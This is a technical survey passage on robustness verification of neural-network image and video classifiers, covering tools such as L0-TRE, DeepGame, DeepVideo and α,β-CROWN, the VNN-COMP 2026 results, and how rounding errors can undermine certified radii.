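In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) dropped the exhaustive search because global optimisation doesn't scale to many dimensions. Their tool, DeepQuant, looks for the steepest average slope, Q, between the original image and any other image in a ball. It then reports the original image's lead divided by Q as a safe radius, much like the plain Lipschitz certificate. But DeepQuant estimates Q by trying images on a graphics processor, so, like CLEVER, it can miss the steepest slope and report a radius that is too large.

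DeepGO is better suited to control systems than to images, because a vehicle's state has only a few variables. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) treat a neural network and the machine it controls as one function from the starting state to the state at a later time. They prove that this function has a Lipschitz constant, but their bound on it grows exponentially with time. Their tool, DeepNNC, estimates a separate constant for each interval between samples, which lets it move quickly through flat regions. It was on average 37 times faster than a version of SHERLOCK for control systems and 768 times faster than ReachNN*. A proven local constant would keep the bounds rigorous, but if the estimate for an interval is too low, the tool can miss a low point there, just as it can with a global estimate that is too low.

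## Bounding how many pixels must change

DeepGO can search every combination of values for eight chosen pixels, but an attacker can choose which pixels to change. L0-TRE, which Ruan and colleagues built for the L0 distance, looks for the smallest number of pixels anywhere in the image that can alter the label.

### Why L0 needs its own method

The images within L0 distance 2 of a three-pixel grey image form three planes that cross at the original, one for each pair of pixels. Each plane extends across the whole space of images because a changed pixel may take any value. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, stress that such a region is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it. For example, if one image changes only the first two pixels and another changes only the third, the image halfway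 between them changes all three.

Most verifiers work on boxes, which don't help here because the smallest box containing every one-pixel change is the whole space of images, and no useful classifier gives every image the same label. DeepGame's grid argument also fails, because small L0 balls can't fill the gaps between grid images. L0-TRE instead searches one set of t pixels at a time and holds the other pixels fixed. Each search has only t dimensions, and ordinary distances and Lipschitz constants work within it.

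The distance to the nearest adversarial example is always a whole number of pixels. If no change to two or fewer pixels alters the label but some change to three does, the distance is three. Ruan and colleagues are inconsistent about what to call this result. They define the maximum safe radius as the largest number of pixels that can change safely, which is two here, but they define robustness as the distance to the nearest misclassified image, which is three. Their results appear to use the distance, since the paper gives a robustness of 2 for an image whose nearest adversarial example changes two pixels.

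### From sets of pixels to bounds

L0-TRE starts with t = 1 and goes through every set of t pixels. For each set T it tries a grid of values, runs the network on the altered images, and keeps the one with the lowest confidence in the original label. The drop in confidence is the set's sensitivity:

sensitivity(T) = c(x) − min c(x′), over images x′ that differ from x only in T

The program then sorts the sets by sensitivity. For the lower bound, it checks the label of the altered image from the most sensitive set. If the label is unchanged, the program rules out adversarial examples t pixels away and goes on to t + 1. If the label has changed, the nearest adversarial example is t pixels away, because the earlier rounds ruled out anything nearer.

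For the upper bound, the program applies changes one at a time, most damaging first, until the label changes. It then undoes any that aren't needed to keep the label wrong.

Suppose a network that classifies images as "cat" or "dog" labels a four-pixel image "cat" with confidence 0.90. The worst change to a single pixel lowers this to 0.60 for pixel p, 0.70 for q, 0.85 for r and 0.88 for s. All four values are above 0.5, so changing one pixel is not enough to change the label. Changing p and q together lowers the confidence to 0.55, and changing r as well lowers it to 0.42, which changes the label to "dog" and gives an upper bound of 3. Undoing the change to q leaves the confidence at 0.48, so changing p and r is enough. The nearest adversarial example is therefore exactly two pixels away, and the program has found it without testing every pair.

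### What parallel hardware changes

The number of sets grows quickly with t. These are the counts for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels:

| Pixels changed | Sets | Runs with 4 values per pixel | Runs with all 256 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 200,704 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 4.9 million | 20 billion |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 5.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Ruan and colleagues put all the altered images into one large array, called a tensor, so that a graphics processor can work on many of them at once. They write that computing all the sensitivities takes a single query to the network, though the network still has to process every image in that query. For pairs of pixels in one digit, the array holds 4.9 million images, which take up about 15 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Their computer had 16 gigabytes of memory, so in practice a program would have to split the query into batches.

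The graphics processor made the computation 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10. Going from single pixels to pairs multiplies the number of runs by about 1,600, which outweighs either speed-up. The increase is greater for larger pictures, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.26 billion pairs.

Ruan and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard. Their proof only counts the runs that a full grid search would need, (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ for n pixels and a step of ε. This shows that grid search is slow, but not that every other method must be. NP-hardness is still plausible, because when t equals the number of pixels, the question is whether any image gets a different label, which is a reachability problem.

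### Does a completed round prove the lower bound?

Ruan and colleagues say their lower bound guarantees safety against any change to that many pixels. The method as printed doesn't prove this, because it checks the wrong image and tries too few pixel values.

The image with the lowest confidence in the original label need not be the one that the network mislabels. Suppose one altered image gets 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox", while another gets 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The program checks the first image because it has the lower confidence in "cat", finds it still labeled "cat", and raises the lower bound. But the network labels the second image "dog", so the new bound is false. The proof assumes that this can't happen, which is true with two classes but not with the ten in MNIST. Fixing this takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed every confidence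 for every altered image and the program only has to check all the labels.

The pixel values are a harder problem because the search tries only 1/ε of them per pixel. Ruan and colleagues set ε to 0.25 for their main experiments (four values), 0.3 for the comparison of network designs and for ImageNet (about three), and 0.5 for the comparison with attacks (two). They state as a theorem that the search finds the exact sensitivity of each set, but it finds only the largest drop among the values it tried, so a grey level between two of them could change the label.

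They argue that Lipschitz continuity controls the error, but the steps are too coarse for that to help. Four evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 are 1/3 apart, so a pixel can be 1/6 from the nearest one. With H = 10, as in the earlier digit example, the Lipschitz bound allows the confidence margin to fall by 1.67 over that distance, which is more than the largest possible margin of 1.

Finer steps would make a proof computationally feasible for changes to one or two pixels. If every altered image tested has a margin above 0.5 and H is 10 in L1, steps of 0.05 are small enough for pairs, because the nearest tested image is then at most 0.05 away. Each pixel needs 21 values, so testing every pair in a digit image takes 135 million runs. DeepGame's grid needed an astronomical number because all 784 pixels could vary at once. For 8-bit image files, trying all 256 grey levels removes the need for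 a Lipschitz constant. L0-TRE's published lower bounds are therefore good evidence about small changes, but not proofs. Neither problem affects the upper bounds.

### Results on digits

Ruan and colleagues ran the main experiments on a notebook computer with two MNIST networks. The smaller network has three convolutional layers, takes digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and has a test accuracy of 98.73 per cent. They tested it on 5,300 images with t up to 3. Shrinking the digits made t = 3 possible, because 196 pixels form only about 1.2 million triples. The larger network takes full-size digits, has tens of thousands of hidden units and is 99.16 per cent accurate. They tested it on 2,400 images with t up to 2.

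On the small network, the first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image. The midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds was 1.97 pixels after that round and the final value was 2.1, so Ruan and colleagues put the error of the estimate below 7 per cent. But a user who stops after one round doesn't know the final value, so they can rely only on the two bounds.

The midpoint can be far off for a single image. For one digit, which Ruan and colleagues chose as one of the worst cases, the first round gave an upper bound of 27 and a lower bound of 1, so the midpoint was 14. The next round narrowed the gap from 26 to 1, so the nearest adversarial example is two or three pixels away. They call 26 the "uncertainty radius", but by their own formula the radius is half the gap, or 13. Most images converged within a few rounds.

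These distances are so small that the same-class assumption is hardly in doubt. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of 349 people could still recognise pictures with up to 5.61 per cent of the pixels distorted, which is 44 pixels in an image of a digit. That limit is too high for deliberate changes, since Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Still, changing three pixels will rarely turn one digit into another.

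Ruan and colleagues also suggest that L0 is a good proxy for physical attacks such as stickers on street signs. A 5-by-5-pixel sticker changes 25 pixels, far more than any lower bound that L0-TRE can compute. A verifier for stickers could take advantage of the pixels being adjacent, because a 5-by-5 square has only 576 possible positions in a digit image.

### Comparing network designs

In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues trained seven MNIST networks with different layers and estimated the robustness of each on 1,000 images, with t up to 2. The two most accurate of these four networks were the least robust:

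| Network | Test accuracy | Convolutional layers | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-1 | 97.75% | 1 | higher |
| DNN-3 | 98.38% | 2 | higher |
| DNN-6 | 99.13% | 3 | lower |
| DNN-7 | 99.41% | 4 | lower |

They conclude that too many layers make a network less robust, and that batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer, may help. The evidence for batch normalisation is a comparison of two networks that differ only in that step. They report only one network of each design, and retraining the same design from a different random start can also change its robustness, so the results are a reason to test a design but not enough to choose one without testing.

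They also ran one round on five ImageNet networks, using 20 random pictures. For the picture they discuss, the nearest adversarial example for AlexNet, an early eight-layer network, was two pixels away. They give VGG-16 a robustness of 15 and call it the most robust of the five. But a single round can rule out only one-pixel changes, so the 15 must come mainly from the upper bound. A better attack could lower it and change the ranking.

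A picture of the sensitivities of single pixels shows which parts of an image the label depends on. Ruan and colleagues also adapted the search to generate test images that switch on hidden units. These images switched on 98.95 per cent of the units in an MNIST network and 98.63 per cent in a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 97.60 and 84.98 per cent for DeepConcolic, a rival test generator.

### What the average supports and what it hides

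Ruan and colleagues define a network's global robustness as the average maximum safe radius over a test set. If the bounds for each image are valid, this average lies between the average lower bound and the average upper bound. If the test images are a random sample, it is also a good estimate of the average for other images from the same source. With 5,300 images and a standard deviation of one pixel, the standard error is about 0.014 pixels.

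The average can therefore be used to compare two networks. The bounds prove that one network has the larger average on a test set only if its average lower bound is above the other's average upper bound, so a higher midpoint isn't enough.

Ruan and colleagues also write that global robustness aims to capture the worst case among a set of inputs, which an average can't do. Suppose one network's nearest adversarial example is three pixels away for every image, while another's is one pixel away for half the images and five for the rest. The average distance is 3 for both, but an attacker can change the second network's label on half the images by changing a single pixel. Reporting the share of images at each distance would show this difference. L0-TRE compares each new label with the network's original one, so the average also includes images that the network misclassifies, and a large radius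 around a wrong label raises the average.

The word "global" has a much stronger meaning elsewhere. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) requires that no two inputs within a given distance of each other get different labels, whether or not they are in a test set. The network may return no label, which it must do near the boundary between two classes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists both kinds of definition and concludes that the field still needs a precise one. *GREAT Score* (2023) contrasts the L0 average, which is limited to a test set, with its own measure, which uses a generative model to represent the whole distribution of images.

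### Lower bounds for more pixels

Checking the sets one by one is infeasible beyond a few pixels, since a digit image has 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Later verifiers prove many sets safe at once. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, which uses a covering design, a collection of larger blocks of pixels chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. If the label stays the same whatever values the pixels in a block take, every set inside that block is safe. When the proof for a block fails, the verifier splits the block into smaller ones. The proofs cover each pixel's full range of values, not just a sample of them.

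Another technique replaces the network's margin with a simpler linear function that never exceeds it. In a linear function each pixel contributes separately, so the worst change to t pixels is to alter the t that can lower the function most. Suppose the function is 0.9 at the original image and the four largest possible drops are 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Changing four pixels can then lower it only to 0.10, so the margin stays positive and the label can't change. The verifier can therefore sort the pixels instead of checking billions of sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added this calculation to CoVerD and made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

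Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, apply the same idea to groups such as "this pixel and any four others". A single successful proof of that kind covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels in a digit. They tested 13 networks on images with no known adversarial example at the distance in question, with a limit of 30 minutes for most of them:

| Pixels changed | Images proved safe | Share |
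|---|---|---|
| 3 | 952 of 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 839 of 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 641 of 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 367 of 646 | 56.8% |

Nearly all of these images are small greyscale pictures of digits or clothes. For CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried only three-pixel changes and proved four of five images safe. Their largest network has 34,688 units, and three-pixel proofs for it took an average of 13 minutes on a server with four H100 GPUs.

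## Running time, network size and rival verifiers

A verifier can scale in three separate ways. It can handle a larger network, let more of the input change, or bring its upper and lower bounds closer together. Each Oxford tool did well on one or two of these and poorly on the rest:

| Tool | Largest networks tested | What could change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 20,000 of 3.2 million values in a hidden layer | No lower bound in pixels |
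| L0-TRE | Five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 | Any one pixel, or up to three in a small digit | Close bounds on digits, loose ones on photographs |
| DeepGO | A 19-layer digit network | Eight chosen pixels | Confidence range to within a set tolerance |
| DeepGame | Small digit, photograph and traffic-sign networks | Every pixel | L2 radius of a digit between 0.012 and 2.84 |

A claim that a tool "scales to state-of-the-art networks" usually concerns only the size of the network.

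### How DeepGame's running time grows

Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve either of DeepGame's games is polynomial in d/τ, the search limit divided by the step size, and exponential in n, the number of input dimensions. The proof counts grid images, because solving a game takes time polynomial in its number of states and each grid image accounts for a fixed number of states. They count two states per image, one for each player. Under their definition, however, player II has a separate state for every feature, so ten features give eleven states per image. This difference doesn't affect the result.

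The polynomial in d/τ has degree n, so it grows exponentially with n. In an L-infinity region with d = 10τ, each pixel has 21 possible values, ignoring the ends of the brightness range. Two pixels give 441 grid images, and halving the step raises this to 1,681. A digit with 784 pixels has 21⁷⁸⁴ grid images, or about 10¹⁰³⁷, and halving the step multiplies that by about 10²²⁸.

DeepGame unfolds the game as a tree instead of building the whole grid. Wu and colleagues put the tree's size at nʰ, where h is the length of the longest play. This gives roughly 1,000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs, the same as for SafeCV. The tree is much larger than the set of images it contains because it has a separate branch for every order of moves. Twenty changes to twenty different pixels can be made in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, all leading to the same image. The A* algorithm,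 as printed, has no step to check whether it has already reached an image.

Wu and colleagues also used the handwritten 4 to measure the effect of input size. They ranked its pixels by saliency, divided them into ten features, and let the search change the two features with the fewest pixels, then more, up to all ten. Every run had the same budget of 10 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound and 1,000 rounds of A* for the lower bound. The gap between the two L2 bounds widened as the number of features grew.

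A thousand rounds of search reach further from the original image when fewer pixels are free to change. With 20 free pixels, at most 40 images are one step from the original and at most 800 are two steps away. A thousand rounds are enough to expand them all, which covers every image up to three steps away. With all 784 pixels free, between 784 and 1,568 images are one step away, and a thousand rounds barely cover those.

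Allowing more pixels to change can only lower the true radius, so some of the fall in the lower bound may reflect a smaller true radius. A widening gap between the upper and lower bounds, however, means that the search is locating the true radius less precisely. The test covers one image and one network. Wu and colleagues say the conclusion "also holds" for feature robustness, but they did not test it.

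### Why depth is cheap and input size is costly

When a tool treats the network as a black box, the network's size affects only how long each run of the network takes. VGG16 has about 230 times as many parameters as DLV's MNIST network, so if the time for one run grew in proportion, the same search would take 230 times as long. Letting three more pixels vary, with ten values each, multiplies the number of runs by 1,000. This is why DeepGO could handle a 19-layer network but only eight pixels, and why its complexity depends on the number of input dimensions rather than the number of neurons.

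Extra undecided ReLUs slow a solver that works through the network's equations more than extra free pixels do. Ten more undecided ReLUs can multiply the number of cases by 1,024, while a few more free pixels add only a few variables.

Depth also makes verification harder for the Oxford tools, because their proofs need a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is the product of the layers' norms and each norm is 1.5, ten more layers multiply it by about 58. The certified radius around a single image then shrinks by the same factor, and a grid needs steps 58 times finer. A search for adversarial examples doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't use the constant.

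### From images to video

Video has far more input dimensions than a still image. Wu and Kwiatkowska extended DeepGame to video by changing the optical flow between frames instead of the pixels. Wu calls the resulting tool DeepVideo.

Optical flow gives each pixel a horizontal speed u and a vertical speed v. The standard equation assumes that a moving point keeps its brightness:

fₓu + f_yv + fₜ = 0

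Here fₓ and f_y are the rates at which brightness changes across the frame, and fₜ is the rate at which it changes over time at a fixed position. If brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel towards the right and the object moves right two pixels per frame, the brightness at a fixed position falls by 0.2 per frame. One equation can't determine two unknown speeds, so practical algorithms also use neighbouring pixels. Wu and Kwiatkowska chose the Farnebäck algorithm, which computes a flow value for every pixel.

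A video with l frames has l − 1 flows. In the game, player I picks one flow and player II changes values within it by steps of tau. The program then applies the altered flow to the original frames and runs the network on the resulting video. The maximum safe radius is the distance between the original video's flow sequence and that of the nearest video with a different label.

To lower the upper bound, the program looks for the flow changes that increase the network's error fastest. It alters one pixel of a frame, measures the change in the error, and divides that change by the size of the flow between the original and altered frames. Wu and Kwiatkowska write this ratio as a product of two factors, one for how the flow affects the features the network extracts from a frame and one for how those features affect the error. The features cancel out in their formulas, so only the change in error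 per unit of flow remains.

The program makes one altered copy of the frame for every pixel. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels therefore needs 50,176 copies, which took about 30 minutes. At that rate, a clip with ten sampled frames takes about five hours before the search begins.

The program uses A* to raise the lower bound, but Wu and Kwiatkowska replace DeepGame's heuristic with the grid width, which is √n × τ in L2. This number is the same for every video, so it can't guide the search, and the program explores the nearest videos first. The heuristic isn't admissible, because an adversarial example may be only one step of τ away. But it doesn't change the search order, and the program reports the distance without it, so the result can still be a valid lower bound on the grid.

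#### Results on sports clips

The network combines VGG16 with an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer. Wu and Kwiatkowska trained it on UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human activities, sampling one frame per second. They report a test accuracy of 99.72 per cent.

Small changes to the flow could alter the label. The network classified one clip as a long jump with 100 per cent confidence, and after a barely visible change as floor gymnastics with 86.1 per cent. Wu and Kwiatkowska computed L2 bounds for two other clips:

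| Clip | Lower bound | A* rounds | Upper bound | Gradient rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 1,000 | 5,670.31 | 20 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 1,500 | 2,100.45 | 20 |

In both cases, the network classified the altered clip as "front crawl" with at least 97 per cent confidence. The upper bound is 107 times the lower bound for the hammer throw and 14 times for the gymnastics. The ratio was larger for the handwritten 4, but these ratios come from different networks and different kinds of change.

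Wu and Kwiatkowska call changes within the lower bound "absolutely safe", which is hard to accept given how few rounds the search runs. If each move raises or lowers one flow value, a single flow offers about 100,000 first moves. A thousand rounds can expand only 1 per cent of the resulting videos, so most videos two steps away remain unexamined, and the nearest of these are only 1.41τ from the original. A lower bound of 52.95 would then require a step size τ of at least 37, which is very large for a flow measured in pixels per frame. The printed definition of a move could also mean shifting every value in a flow at once. The search would then have fewer moves to try, but it would miss all changes to individual values. Wu and Kwiatkowska do not report the step size, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

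They also write that the guarantee covers every input within the bound, not just a discrete subset. To get that guarantee, the user would have to subtract the grid's covering radius from the bound, and this radius is at least 112τ for one flow. With single-value moves, if the search has completed only one or two levels, the subtraction leaves nothing of the bound.

A safe radius measured in optical flow also doesn't protect against changes in brightness. Wu and Kwiatkowska observe that brightening a frame hardly affects its flow, and present this as an advantage because the motion is the same. But the network classifies the frames, not the flow, so a change in brightness could alter the label while the flow distance stays close to zero.

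They therefore tested brightness separately, raising every pixel in a frame by the same amount. After ten rounds, the lower bound for the hammer throw was 548.68 in L2, compared with 52.95 earlier. The new figure is almost exactly √(2 × 150,528), the distance produced by raising all 150,528 values in each of two frames by 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would turn both frames white, so the scale must run from 0 to 255. The change is then one grey level, which nobody would see even though the L2 distance is in the hundreds. The only smaller change of this kind is to brighten a single frame by one level.

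Wu and Kwiatkowska found that the lower bound rises faster when the search is allowed to change fewer flows, which matches the result for features in images. Rounds of A* took minutes at first and hours once the tree was large. Wu and Kwiatkowska suggest the method could also handle a partly covered camera lens, but say it would need further work for rotated or mirrored video.

### Solving the network's equations

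While the Oxford group was developing its search methods, other researchers built verifiers that use the network's weights directly. A ReLU network is linear except at its ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and this switching makes verification difficult.

Reluplex (2017) extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear equations, then repairs any ReLU whose output doesn't match its input. If repeated repairs fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. The answer is exact in principle. Wu and colleagues put its limit at the time at about 300 ReLUs. To find a maximum safe radius, other researchers ran Reluplex in a binary search over distances.

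Mixed-integer programming gives each switch a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU's input x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

These conditions force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then find the nearest image with a different label. ReLUs whose input can't change sign need no switch, so tight bounds l and u make the problem much smaller. Early versions were slow, as SHERLOCK's times in the comparison with DeepGO showed.

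Linear bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. When a ReLU's input x can be either negative or positive, with bounds l and u, CROWN and its relatives enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is s·x, with a slope s between 0 and 1. The program substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the confidence margin. It then minimises this function by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. All the pixels can change at once, and the calculation takes about as much work as a few runs of the network per layer.

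Suppose the margin is 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, where x is a unit's input and lies between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.2. With s = 0, the lower line replaces the ReLU with zero, and the bound is −0.3, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. Setting s = 0.5 cancels the x terms and raises the bound to exactly 0.2. The program can also reach 0.2 by splitting the problem at x = 0, because the margin is 0.2 + 0.5x for positive x and 0.2 − 0.5x for negative x, and neither falls below 0.2.

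This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. It makes the method complete for ReLU networks in principle, because every ReLU is linear once the program has split on all the undecided ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both improvements. Its α part adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, and its β part accounts for each split in the bound.

### Results in the 2026 competition

Verification researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams took part in 2026 with 13 tools. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark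 scores 100, and the others score a proportion of that.

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the leading tools in the main track, with a maximum score of 2,400, were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | Linear bounds with branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | Several kinds of bounds with branch and bound |
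| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | Geometric enclosures with branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | Logical solver combined with bounds |

α,β-CROWN also came first in the extended track. Its team, led by Huan Zhang, had already won for the fourth year in a row in 2024, as Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

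Neither Reluplex nor its successor, Marabou, was among the 13 tools, but the Reluplex test problems are still in use. They concern the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and takes the values of l and u from its own linear bounds.

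The ACAS Xu results also show how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a counterexample with an ordinary attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound. It proved 54 of the 139 safe cases, while α,β-CROWN proved them all.

The competition has 18 problems for VGG-16, the network on which DLV searched part of one layer. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 safe. Unlike DLV's "safe" verdict for a street sign, these proofs cover a stated set of input images, including those between grid points.

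The best tools still fail on some large problems. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 3,072 inputs and at least 2.5 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems. On 45 problems involving German traffic signs, it found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any case safe. These traffic-sign networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, unlike the ones in the Oxford experiments.

Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. The organisers' report describes six such networks and 60,000 robustness problems, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of the problems overall, and on 14 per cent of those for a wide CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity distance of 2/255.

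None of the 13 tools comes from Oxford or builds on DLV, SafeCV, DeepGame, DeepGO or L0-TRE. Monte Carlo tree search, one of the Oxford group's favourite techniques, does appear in a different role. ACT, which came tenth, draws on earlier work that uses it to choose which part of a branch-and-bound tree to explore next. The proof still comes from the bounds, so an unlucky choice can slow verification but can't produce a false "safe" result.

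### Independent tests of DLV

There is little independent evidence on how well DLV scales. The re-implementation by Liu and colleagues is so much simpler than the original that its speed would be poor evidence of DLV's. Bu and colleagues ran the original tool, but their test concerned rounding, and they did not measure how DLV's running time grows or check whether its "safe" verdicts are correct.

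DLV was by far the slowest in Wu and colleagues' comparison of six attacks. Wu, Huang and Kwiatkowska helped to write both DLV and DeepGame, so the comparison is not independent. It also measures only the time to find adversarial examples. Comparing proofs would have required a shared definition of the region, and DLV's regions in hidden layers don't correspond to any distance between images.

### The case for anytime bounds and query-only access

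Wu and colleagues argue that DeepGame has advantages over its rivals because it improves both bounds for as long as it runs and needs only a Lipschitz constant, not access to the network's architecture or weights.

Anytime bounds are useful because a verifier that tests only one distance may run for an hour and return nothing. In 2018, FastLin and CROWN could fairly be criticised for lacking them, since they computed a single lower bound and had no way to improve it. The criticism was less fair to the exact methods, because a binary search with Reluplex also narrows an interval, and a mixed-integer solver that minimises the distance keeps both its best solution and a proven lower bound while it runs.

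Branch and bound then removed the advantage over CROWN as well, because every split can tighten the bound. A user who wants a radius can run such a verifier at several distances, as with DeepGO. Wu and colleagues add that DeepGame is guaranteed to reach the exact radius eventually. But at a fixed step size, a finished search finds only the nearest adversarial example on the grid, and the exponential growth with n makes even that infeasible for whole images.

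Query-only access matters to someone who tests a commercial classifier or a network with unusual layers. SobolBox, a competition entry by a single developer, shows what this approach can do today. It samples the allowed inputs evenly, then searches near the lowest and highest outputs for a violation. If it finds none, it may answer "safe", but its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It came twelfth. Four of the benchmarks show how strongly its success depends on the number of inputs:

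| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by SobolBox | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 157 | 186 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 203 | 1,080 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 4 | 99 |

SobolBox nearly matched the winner on generators with up to 68 million parameters, although it received penalties for the two problems it didn't solve. On a sentence classifier with only 4,000 parameters but 30 inputs, it solved fewer than a fifth of the problems, all by finding counterexamples. SobolBox ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect from a tool that treats the network as a black box.

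Query-only methods are still useful for finding counterexamples and for studying systems with only a few inputs. They are less useful for proofs, which require a proven Lipschitz constant, because anyone who can supply that constant has the weights and could run a bound-propagation verifier instead.

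## Checking what a reported radius certifies

Suppose a tester reports that "the handwritten 7 is safe within radius 0.6", based on a grid search and a Lipschitz constant. Five questions, asked in this order, show how much the result guarantees:

1. Which norm did the tester use, and in what units?
2. Does the bound hold for all real-valued images, or only for those on a grid?
3. Could every dimension change, or only some of them?
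4. Where did the Lipschitz constant come from?
5. Did the search finish?

The following answers come from an invented log. The distance is L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.6 allows one pixel to change by 153 grey levels, or all 784 pixels to change by five levels each. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, the same radius would not allow even one pixel to change by one level, so the result would hold for any network on image files, which store only whole grey levels.

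The search changed pixels in steps of 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels, so it skipped most 8-bit images as well as the real-valued images in between. To get a radius that also holds for the skipped images, we have to subtract the grid's covering radius from 0.6. If all 784 pixels could change, the covering radius would be 14 × 0.05 = 0.7, which is more than 0.6, so the search would not certify any positive radius.

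The search changed only four pixels. The covering radius for four dimensions is ½ × √4 × 0.05 = 0.05, which leaves 0.55. This result applies only to those four pixels, so changing a fifth by one grey level could still alter the label.

The subtraction is valid only if every grid image in the region has a confidence margin of at least 0.05 × H. The smallest margin in the log is 0.45, and the tester used H = 8, which requires 0.40. However, 8 is only the steepest slope the tester saw while sampling. The product of the layers' norms gives a proven value of 40, which would require a margin of 2, twice the largest possible. The grid therefore proves nothing about real-valued images. The plain certificate still holds and, with a margin of 0.9 at the original image, gives a radius of 0.9/40 = 0.0225. This is about 27 times smaller than 0.6, but it applies even if every pixel changes. For image files,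 it covers a change of one grey level in any 32 pixels.

Finally, the search ran out of time. It had worked outwards and tried every grid image up to distance 0.5, or about 49,000 of the 102,000 grid images within 0.6. The tool then printed the search limit as if the search had finished. The tester can therefore claim only that changing the four pixels in steps of 0.05 does not alter the label within 0.5, and that no change at all alters it within 0.0225.

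### From the proof to the running program

Even the radius of 0.0225 applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries, and sometimes between runs on the same machine. Rounding errors in either the verifier's calculations or the network's can invalidate a certificate.

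Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the certified region for an image that the network mislabelled when run. They used 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five standard ways of computing the convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since CROWN certified none of the darkened MNIST images, but Jia and Rinard also obtained false certificates from CROWN when they could design the network themselves.

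In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples within the certified radius without first altering the test images or the network. On an MNIST network, up to 15 per cent of their attacks succeeded. That figure is based on calculated distances, which are also subject to rounding. When they required the true distance to be within the radius, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did.

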